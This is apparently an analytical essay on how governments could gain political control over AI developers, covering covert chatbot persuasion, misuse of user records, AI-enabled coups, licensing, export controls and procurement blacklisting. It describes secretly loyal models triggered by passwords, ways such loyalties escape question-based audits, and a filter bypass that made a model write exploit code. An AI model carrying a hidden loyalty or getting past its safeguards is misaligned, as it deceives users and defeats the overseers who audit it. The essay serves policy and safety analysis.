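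The gap between 1 and 21 points is partly due to timing, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately and that of the covert one after up to eight weeks. But even when the chatbot had had a chance to argue covertly in the previous 24 hours, people moved less than a third as far as those in the open conversation. Covert persuasion also hurt the product commercially, since users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

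A determined party could persuade somewhat more effectively than the models tested by Velez and colleagues, who used only restrained system instructions. Training a model to persuade can make it up to 51 per cent more convincing, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, although the most persuasive style, packed with factual claims, also tended to be less accurate.

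A party doesn't need to control a leading developer to get a persuasive model, however, because campaigns can rent one or download one with open weights. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that a tenfold increase in a model's computing power adds only about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. In survey experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), described in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, models from four American developers beat standard campaign advertisements. Controlling a developer would mostly give a party access to the developer's existing audience, and the covert experiment suggests that this audience is hard to persuade without its noticing.

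The independent Russian channel NTV reduced the government party's vote share by almost 9 percentage points in 1999. But NTV's editors chose what to broadcast, whereas a chatbot usually discusses politics only when its user raises it. Anthropic found that about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with its Claude models in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

Withholding information may therefore be more useful to a ruling party than arguing. Someone who asks about a minister's contracts has already raised the subject, and may stop looking after a vague answer. Neither experiment tested this. A difference of 1 point could still decide a close election, but the evidence so far gives little support to the idea that a party could quietly persuade a country to re-elect it.

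### What users reveal

People tell chatbots about their health, their debts and their quarrels with their employers. A party with access to these conversations could search them for officials who had asked how to contact a journalist, or read an opposition campaign's draft strategy. This would not require changing the model, so users would see no difference.

Sorting AI conversations by subject is already routine. Anthropic's figure on election-related conversations came from software that sorted 250,000 conversations this way while protecting users' privacy. A developer that linked similar labels to account names would have a list of politically active people.

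Governments have reused data like this before. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six state AI systems, including American licence-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform in Xinjiang. In both democracies and autocracies, they found officials combining data from ordinary administration for use in law enforcement or political punishment. They chose the six systems because of what was already known about them, so the comparison can't show how common this is, and none of the six used chatbot records. Still, chatbot records seem to offer a ruling party more immediate help than covert persuasion does, with less risk of exposure.

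### Forethought's argument about exclusive access

The most far-reaching account of what control could bring is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper argues that a small group or even one person could use AI to seize control of a state.

1. AI systems will surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and their owners will be able to run millions of copies.
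2. Leaders have always needed soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse an order or report it. AI systems that do the same work could obey one person.
3. Access to the strongest systems will narrow. Rising costs will leave fewer developers, and within each company executives or senior officials will be able to demand unrestricted use on grounds of security or productivity.
4. People with that access could make later models loyal to themselves, openly or in secret, and outsiders with weaker AI may be unable to find out.

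Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could search every opponent's records for minor offences, or look for loopholes in constitutional limits. Replacing civil servants with AI systems would also remove people who might have refused to help with this.

Forethought wrote in its April 2025 report that all this would require AI far more capable than the systems of the time. Models have improved quickly since, and the experiments with debaters and canvassers suggest that the premise about persuasion is already true, at least in text conversations.

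The third premise also has some support. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that build them, where staff may use them with fewer safeguards and the public knows very little about them. A government that obtained such a model months before its release would have an advantage that its opponents might not know about. That advantage would be smaller if several developers had similar models, because the opposition could soon buy something nearly as good. Forethought says that a single dominant project would make a coup much more likely.

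The most disputed potential gain is a model with a hidden loyalty, which advances one person's or organisation's interests while appearing to serve everyone. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, such a model might do this only after receiving a particular password, or it might look for opportunities in every conversation. Forethought judged in 2025 that inserting a hidden loyalty into a prominent model undetected would be very difficult, but that AI systems able to do AI research would make it much easier. A single executive could then instruct them to do the work, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty to the next.

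*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* takes the threat seriously but gives reasons to think defenders could manage it. Somebody has to give the instruction to create a secret loyalty, so a company can monitor the messages its staff send to AI researchers. Auditors can test for loyalty to specific people, and the essay counts only about 25 high-priority suspects, mainly senior officials and company leaders. Models from different companies are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so they can check one another's work.

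That last defence is weakest against a government. The essay makes an exception for anyone able to compromise every leading company, and the US government has legal power over nearly all of them. The essay also predicts that one company will pull ahead, which would leave no equally advanced company to check its models.

In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar discussed the broader objection that almost everyone, including some of today's elites, would lose if a few people gained this much power, so they should unite to stop it. Hadshar replied that events might move too fast, that people might not notice or might be busy with a war or mass unemployment, and that AI profits could buy off many who would otherwise resist. Some of this already happens in ordinary backsliding, where people who dislike the result often fail to act together.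 But her conclusion relies on several institutions failing at once.

A party in office may not need AI systems with hidden loyalties. Under the theory that the president must control the whole executive branch, AI systems that put presidential orders first would look like proper accountability. Forethought imagines a popular president who openly installs such systems with minimal legal checks. This seems the more likely danger, because the government would need only to buy the systems and obtain a legal opinion, and the public might be unable to stop it even while seeing it happen.

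### Published rules and outside audits

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Outsiders can test whether the models follow them. If a document promises equal treatment of political parties, a researcher can ask the same question about a minister and an opposition leader, changing only the name, repeat it many times because answers vary, and compare the results. Saved answers from earlier months would show when a change began.

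A published rule also makes it harder to pressure the company in secret. To comply, the company would have to change the document publicly or train its model to break it, and an employee who objects can point to the exact sentence. The document is much less useful if the government receives a separate version of the model that follows different rules. Forethought therefore recommends showing the full rules for sensitive uses to several independent groups, including legislators from all major parties, and publishing a redacted version.

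External tests work best at detecting broad slants. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot says, so auditors can look for it. Auditors are less likely to find behaviour that only a password or a particular kind of user triggers. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train open-weight models to have hidden loyalties that escape audits based only on questions and answers. To go beyond such audits, auditors need access to the weights, the training data and the records of who changed what.

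Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and storing it in several places. This would reveal secret retraining, but not a new system instruction or output filter, which are the easiest ways to change a model's politics. An auditor would also need a log of instructions and filters, and records of every access to the weights to detect copying.

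The risk of audits depends on who carries them out. A regulator with the right to inspect every model for bias could use that right to demand the bias it wants, as captured media regulators have done with content rules. Auditors chosen by several bodies, with the right to publish their findings, would be harder to use in this way. They could still fail to detect misuse of user records, because reading users' conversations doesn't change the model's answers.

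## Licences, merger approvals and export controls

A government can influence a company without threatening it if the company already needs official permission to do business. Broadcasters' licences expire on fixed dates, large mergers need regulators' approval, and companies need a licence to export some products. Officials usually have to prove a breach to cancel a valid licence, but they may not have to prove anything to let one expire or to leave an application unanswered.

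A government can use licensing to influence a broadcaster even if it always renews that broadcaster's licence. Suppose a channel's critical reporting will earn $10 million before its licence comes up for renewal, and renewal is worth $500 million. If the owner believes the reporting raises the chance of a refusal by 3 percentage points, the expected loss is $15 million, more than the reporting earns. The owner drops the reporting, the government renews the licence, and nobody can point to an act of censorship. Occasional refusals of other channels' licences keep the owner worried.

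### Broadcasters that lost their permission

RCTV was Venezuela's oldest private television channel and a fierce opponent of President Hugo Chávez. In April 2002 it supported a coup that removed him for two days, and it showed films and cartoons while crowds demanded his return. In December 2006, weeks after winning re-election, Chávez announced that the government would not renew RCTV's licence, which expired on 27 May 2007. He called its owners coup-plotters. Officials also said, more neutrally, that the state needed the frequency for a new public service channel.

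Venezuela's government refused to renew the licence of RCTV, a broadcaster that had backed the 2002 overthrow of Hugo Chávez, the elected president. Few democracies would happily renew such a licence, but no court had convicted RCTV of anything. The government did renew the licence of RCTV's rival Venevisión, which expired on the same day. Venevisión had behaved much the same way in 2002 but later toned down its politics. RCTV moved to cable, and in 2010 the authorities made cable companies drop it after it refused to carry Chávez's speeches. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 2015 that the government's real aim had been to punish the channel for its editorial line. The court ordered Venezuela to give the frequency back, and Venezuela refused.

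In the Philippines, Congress grants broadcasters their franchises, usually for 25 years. The franchise of ABS-CBN, the largest network, expired on 4 May 2020. President Rodrigo Duterte had complained for years that the network failed to air campaign advertisements he had paid for in 2016, and he had publicly promised to block its renewal. Bills to renew the franchise were still in a House committee when it expired. The regulator had previously let broadcasters stay on air while Congress considered their renewals, but the next day, after a warning from the government's top lawyer, it ordered ABS-CBN to stop broadcasting.

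On 10 July 2020 a committee of the Philippine House of Representatives voted 70 to 11 against a new franchise for the broadcaster ABS-CBN, citing its foreign investors, its chairman's dual citizenship, its taxes and its treatment of workers. Tax officials had told lawmakers that it owed nothing. Its main rival, GMA, had raised foreign money through the same kind of security, and President Rodrigo Duterte had signed GMA's renewal in 2017. ABS-CBN laid off thousands of people, and in 2022 the regulator gave its main channel to a company controlled by a billionaire ally of Duterte. Duterte's office insisted throughout that he was neutral, and because the committee rejected the franchise, no bill reached him to sign or veto.

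Hungary's government had a respectable argument for replacing its media regulator in 2010. The old board had split along party lines, and in 2009 it had divided the two national commercial radio licences between bidders with ties to the two main parties. The new Media Council ended the stalemate because Orbán's two-thirds majority chose all five members and included none from the opposition. The council awarded radio frequencies, could impose heavy fines, and had a say in media mergers. It refused to extend the licence of Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, over paperwork breaches.

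The Hungarian Media Council's power over mergers probably mattered more than its power over licences. In 2011 it stopped two foreign publishers, Ringier and Axel Springer, from merging their Hungarian businesses, saying the merger would leave too few independent owners. They got approval in 2014 after selling several titles, including Népszabadság, the leading opposition daily. Its new owner closed the paper in October 2016 and within weeks sold the publishing company to a firm linked to Lőrinc Mészáros, a friend of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. The 2018 merger of pro-government outlets was not reviewed in this way because the government declared it to be of national strategic importance.

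### The Paramount–Skydance merger

The law forbids the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from censoring broadcasters, but the commission must approve transfers of station licences. Paramount, the owner of the CBS network, held 28 of these licences when it agreed in July 2024 to an $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance.

In October 2024 Trump, then a candidate, sued CBS over its editing of an interview with his opponent, Kamala Harris. Many lawyers thought the case was weak. After Trump took office, the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, reopened a complaint about the interview that his predecessor had dismissed. At the time, the FCC was deciding whether to approve a merger between CBS's owner, Paramount, and Skydance. On 1 July 2025 Paramount settled Trump's lawsuit for $16 million, most of it for his future presidential library. On 24 July the FCC approved the merger by two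 votes to one. Skydance had promised to have no diversity programmes, to air a range of political viewpoints, and to employ an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias at CBS.

Carr denied any link between the settlement and the approval. He said that Americans no longer trusted the national news media and that he welcomed Skydance's promises. The commission has a legal duty to consider the public interest, and past commissions have also extracted promises, for example about local news. The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, objected that Skydance's promises gave the government a say in a newsroom's editorial judgement. Skydance offered the commitments itself, so no one had to order them. A company in that position has a strong incentive to guess what the chairman wants and little reason to sue over terms it proposed.

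### The order that took Claude offline

In early 2026, American AI developers did not need federal permission to release a model, so they had no such application pending. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), seemed to keep it that way. It told the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other outside partners got it. The order expressly did not authorise a mandatory licence.

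On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations for use in defending computer systems, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export-control directive that required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could have access to either model. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was switching both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

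The directive was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to China. They take effect without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

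It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department told businesses in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

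The department's best reply is that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the existing rules weigh against this reply. They don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person could laboriously work the source code out. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggested that an answer which helps someone build a cyberweapon might be controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and it used a rule about the spies of a few countries to shut out every foreigner. One customer, a legal software company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June.

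The White House gave security reasons for its export controls on Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way to get past Fable 5's filters and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code to exploit one. Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the bypass enabled a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

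This argument deserves more weight than Anthropic's supporters gave it at the time. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled humans. Only Anthropic's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. They included filters, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and later checks for misuse. If officials believed these safeguards had failed, waiting months for a formal rule would have been reckless.

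Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. About 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They said Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good.

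Officials treated the bypass as a sign that the filters could fail, while Anthropic stressed how little this particular failure had let through. The company's tests are good evidence for its point, but they do not settle the officials' concern that the filters could fail, although Anthropic also said that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a general way round them.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved users, which Fortune (2026) put at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models.

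Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, at the cost of flagging more harmless programming requests. It also made four commitments:

1. Government testers would get earlier access to its strongest models and to their safeguards.
2. The company would tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and misuse, and share its reports on such threats before publishing them.
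3. It would assign staff and a significant amount of computing power to joint research with the government.
4. It would work with officials and competitors on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Neither side has said which of these things, if any, persuaded Lutnick. On the day of the withdrawal, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the reason was unclear.

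### Was it political leverage?

The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that the designation was retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*), but a divided appeals panel later upheld it (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the June directive by writing that each day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the directive, CyberScoop reports.

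There is also evidence against this reading. The warning came from Amazon, which loses money if Anthropic does. The government also reportedly asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models, which went only to a small group of partners on 26 June (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). None of the four published commitments concerns the military uses that started the quarrel with the Pentagon, or what Claude tells people about politics. If officials wanted concessions on those subjects, they do not seem to have got them.

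The five questions for telling regulation from partisan control give a mixed answer:

1. **Was the rule general?** No. It named two models from one company.
2. **Did officials state their reasons and support them?** Only in part. Lutnick's letter named a danger, but Anthropic said it gave no details and that the evidence came by word of mouth. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the technical evaluations, the legal authority and the criteria for lifting the controls, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).
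3. **Did the firm get notice and a hearing?** It had several hours of tense phone calls. After the order, its engineers met officials almost daily, which is faster than most hearings but left no public record.
4. **Would officials have treated a friendly firm alike?** OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got an order. That looks like favouritism unless Anthropic really did refuse to act voluntarily, as officials say, and OpenAI agreed.
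5. **Could a court or a later government undo it?** Yes, and Lutnick did so himself after 18 days. But the order took effect at once, and the customer's lawsuit was only a week old when he withdrew it.

I think this was hasty security regulation by officials who already disliked the company, and the public evidence does not show that they acted for the party's benefit. But the procedure would not have stopped an official who was acting for the party. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

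At the same hearing, Kessler was asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they skip the process in the June order. A developer deciding whether to volunteer has to consider that, even if Kessler never sends another letter.

The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had previewed it mainly to large companies and largely left out developers of open models. In October, Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto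 AI* as a licensing system in practice. It was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether participating companies could share models with foreign governments. When the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials applied them evenly.

### The price of Nvidia's export licences

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, found in 2025 that it could negotiate the terms of an export licence. In April the Commerce Department told the company it needed licences to sell its H20 chip to China, because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on unsold stock and orders. In July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and the department agreed to grant licences.

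In August it emerged that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips in China in exchange for the licences. Trump said that he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had talked him down. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 there if the government got 25 per cent of the revenue.

This arrangement had two legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export-control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. In January 2026 the administration got round both by placing a 25 per cent import tariff on certain advanced chips. The chips are made in Taiwan, and those bound for China would pass through the United States, where the government would collect the money through the tariff.

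Officials had some reasons for allowing Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. The H20 was far from Nvidia's best product, and China has less reason to build its own chips if it buys American ones. But a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to a Chinese military laboratory. Either the risk was acceptable without the money, or the government was selling permission to take an unacceptable risk. In both cases, a court or a congressional committee would find it harder to take the government's next security justification at face value.

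The revenue-sharing deal turned a licence that is supposed to depend on security into something to bargain over in the president's office. This was not partisan control, because the money went to the public purse and AMD got the same terms. But an AI developer that needed a licence to serve foreign customers could face a similar demand, and officials could ask it to change its model's behaviour instead of sharing revenue.

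### The case for licensing frontier models

Governments license aircraft and medicines because one bad product can kill many people who had no say in its release. A similar argument applies to an AI model that can break into computer networks. Its developer earns money by releasing it quickly, while other people bear much of the damage if the safeguards fail. Governments also have classified information about hostile states' plans that a company cannot easily get. If a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so any inspection has to happen before release.

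Days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks in one of four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. In the essay, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), he added that the decision should draw on outside assessments and that there must be protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the letter, Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed for a written process to replace case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

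OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but have no power to block their release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

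A costly approval process would burden both companies less than it would a new competitor, and a federal law that overrides state laws, which OpenAI wants, would spare them from complying with several sets of rules. Their arguments may still be right, but these interests are a reason to look closely at who helps write the tests.

Members of Congress have proposed several versions:

| Proposal (2026) | What it would do | Power to stop a model |
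|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, House bill, July | Require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers | Not among its main provisions |
| "Kill switch" bill, House, July | Make developers able to shut a model down | Yes, Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Create a legal duty of care and override state AI laws | Yes, the government could block unsafe models |

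Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) each describe a House bill backed by Democrats and Republicans. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a third bill, in the Senate.

In June the Commerce Department stopped a model with a private letter that relied on a doubtful reading of an export law. A licensing law could leave officials with less discretion than they have now if it included published tests and a right of appeal, and if it stopped them from returning to the export law whenever they disliked the result.

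### Who would hold the licence

To keep politics out of licensing decisions, legislators have traditionally given them to commissions whose members the president can dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court largely removed this option in Trump v. Slaughter on 29 June 2026, the day before Lutnick withdrew his controls.

Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving any of the reasons the law required. The Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such commissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning, which follows the unitary executive theory that anyone who uses executive power must answer to the president. Under this reasoning,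 an agency uses executive power when it writes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them in federal court. An AI regulator that could refuse licences would surely do at least one of these.

The Court formally decided only the FTC's case. On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, it upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition. Under OpenAI's proposal, the testing centre would not be independent. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior member of the cabinet, and a commerce secretary signed the June letter.

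Formal protection from dismissal may have mattered less than people assumed. The law that created the FCC never expressly limited the president's power to dismiss commissioners, yet for decades most presidents treated the agency as independent. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, told senators in December 2025 that it was not, and the agency removed the word "independent" from the description of itself on its website.

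Congress can still write rules about how an agency decides. It could require published criteria, a minimum number of members present, or more votes than the president's party has seats. But a president who can dismiss members could leave the agency without enough of them to act. For example, if a five-member AI commission needs four votes to act and the president dismisses the two members from the opposition party, the remaining three can't make any decisions.

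The effect of the dismissals depends on what the law requires when the commission doesn't act. If developers need the commission's approval before a release, the dismissals block every new model, and the president can offer to fill the seats in return for concessions. If a model may be released after 30 days unless four commissioners vote to block it, the dismissals leave the president unable to block any release. That protects companies from partisan control, but nobody could stop a dangerous model until the Senate confirmed new members. OpenAI's rule on missed deadlines works this way and carries the same risk.

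Congress would also probably have trouble withdrawing any power it grants. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in Slaughter that a president would probably veto any attempt to take power back from an agency, so Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override the veto. The next president would inherit a power to block models that had looked safe under the current one.

An emergency power with a time limit would avoid some of these problems. Officials could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after, say, 14 days unless they persuaded a judge, in closed session if necessary, that the danger was real. Under that rule Lutnick could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but he would have had to show a judge the evidence from Amazon by 26 June, the day he instead sent Anthropic a list of the customers it was allowed to serve.

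## Government contracts, state money and blacklisting

A company has no right to a government contract. Officials must give a legal ground for cancelling a licence, but they can choose another supplier much as any other customer would. Government spending is therefore a convenient way to reward loyal firms and discipline critical ones, since a firm that loses government business can seldom prove that it deserved to keep it.

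### State advertising in Hungary and Argentina

Governments pay to advertise vaccination campaigns, state lotteries and tax deadlines, and officials choose which newspapers and channels get the money. An outlet may get more of it for innocent reasons, such as having the older readers a ministry wants to reach. To separate favouritism from these reasons, Szeidl and Szucs (2021), in *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange*, studied Hungarian outlets when they changed hands or when their owners' relations with the government changed. A newspaper's readership changes little in the week after a sale, so it cannot explain a sudden jump in state advertising. Outlets whose owners were close to the government received far more state advertising than the market would explain, and they reported much less on the government's corruption scandals.

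Lajos Simicska, an old friend of Viktor Orbán, owned a media group that included the daily *Magyar Nemzet* and profited from state advertising. After the two men fell out publicly in February 2015, his outlets lost that advertising and began to cover the government's scandals. He closed the newspaper in April 2018, days after Orbán won another election.

An owner who admired the government might print flattering news without getting anything in return. Szeidl and Szucs used a mathematical model to separate that motive from an exchange of favours. They found that the exchange explained the pattern at private outlets, while ideology also mattered at state-owned ones. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but Simicska's case fits it.

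*State Advertising as an Instrument of Transformation of the Media Market in Hungary* (Bátorfy and Urbán, 2019) tracks state advertising spending from 2006 to 2017. The spending already favoured friendly outlets under the Socialist-led governments before 2010. Under Orbán it became far more concentrated, first on Simicska's companies and then, after the two men fell out, on a new group of loyal owners. Bátorfy and Urbán argue that state advertising reshaped the whole market by keeping outlets in business that readers and private advertisers would not have supported. Their figures use list prices, before discounts, so the shares are more reliable than the totals.

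*Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) compared government advertising in Argentina's four main newspapers with the front-page space each paper gave to government corruption each month from 1998 to 2007. An extra 260,000 pesos of advertising a month (in 2000 prices, when a peso was worth a dollar) was associated with 0.23 fewer front pages of scandal coverage. Monthly coverage typically varied by about 1.3 front pages, so the effect was noticeable but modest, and scandals still reached the front page. The result held when each paper was compared only with itself under the same president, so it does not merely reflect some papers favoring some presidents.

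The correlation cannot show whether government money kept papers from criticizing the government or whether the government cut off papers that had embarrassed it. In either case, an editor would conclude that critical coverage puts that money at risk.

In 2007, Argentina's Supreme Court decided a case about the province of Neuquén, which had stopped advertising in the newspaper *Río Negro* after it reported a bribery scandal. The court held that newspapers have no right to state advertising, but that a government may not withdraw it to punish coverage. American courts have since had to make a similar distinction for AI.

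### Conditions on what agencies buy

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Agencies must write these terms into their contracts, and a supplier that loses a contract for breaking them must pay the cost of removing its model.

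Google's Gemini gave the government a real example of the problem in 2024, when it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers and American founders. Google apologised and paused the feature. An agency that uses a model to summarise research has good reason to insist on accuracy. The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

The neutrality rule is worded generally, but the order's examples of ideology all come from the left, such as critical race theory and "systemic racism". Political appointees run the agencies that decide whether a supplier has broken the rule. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 reduced the danger somewhat by letting suppliers comply largely through documents that explain how a model works and how people should use it. A developer could still apply the federal standard to its private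 customers to avoid paying for a separate government version.

The Defense Department set a condition on how AI is used rather than on what it outputs. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. A developer that accepts the clause cannot forbid a use that the law allows. The rule applied to all suppliers and Hegseth announced it openly, so taken alone it looks like ordinary procurement policy.

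### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) sets out the history of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

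Anthropic's terms for military customers already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills targets without a person deciding.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The department asked the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept these two.

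On weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be trusted with killing. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. For example, officials can lawfully buy many kinds of personal data, and an AI system could combine scattered records into a detailed file on almost anyone. As models improve, the weapons objection could disappear, but the surveillance objection would get stronger.

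The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the two restrictions would have had little practical effect, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to set them.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. This is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier from some or all defence work. As an alternative, he mentioned using emergency production powers to compel the company to supply its models.

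Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. In the post announcing the order, he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" in his own post. He ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

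Agencies with no part in the dispute complied within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Claude, and the personnel office blocked it. The State Department told staff to cancel everything "per POTUS". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on the next working day that his department was withdrawing.

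The official reasoning came afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memorandum on the danger the company posed, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." It would be odd to write this to a company he considered a likely saboteur, which suggests that the designation was partly a bargaining tool.

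### The government's case

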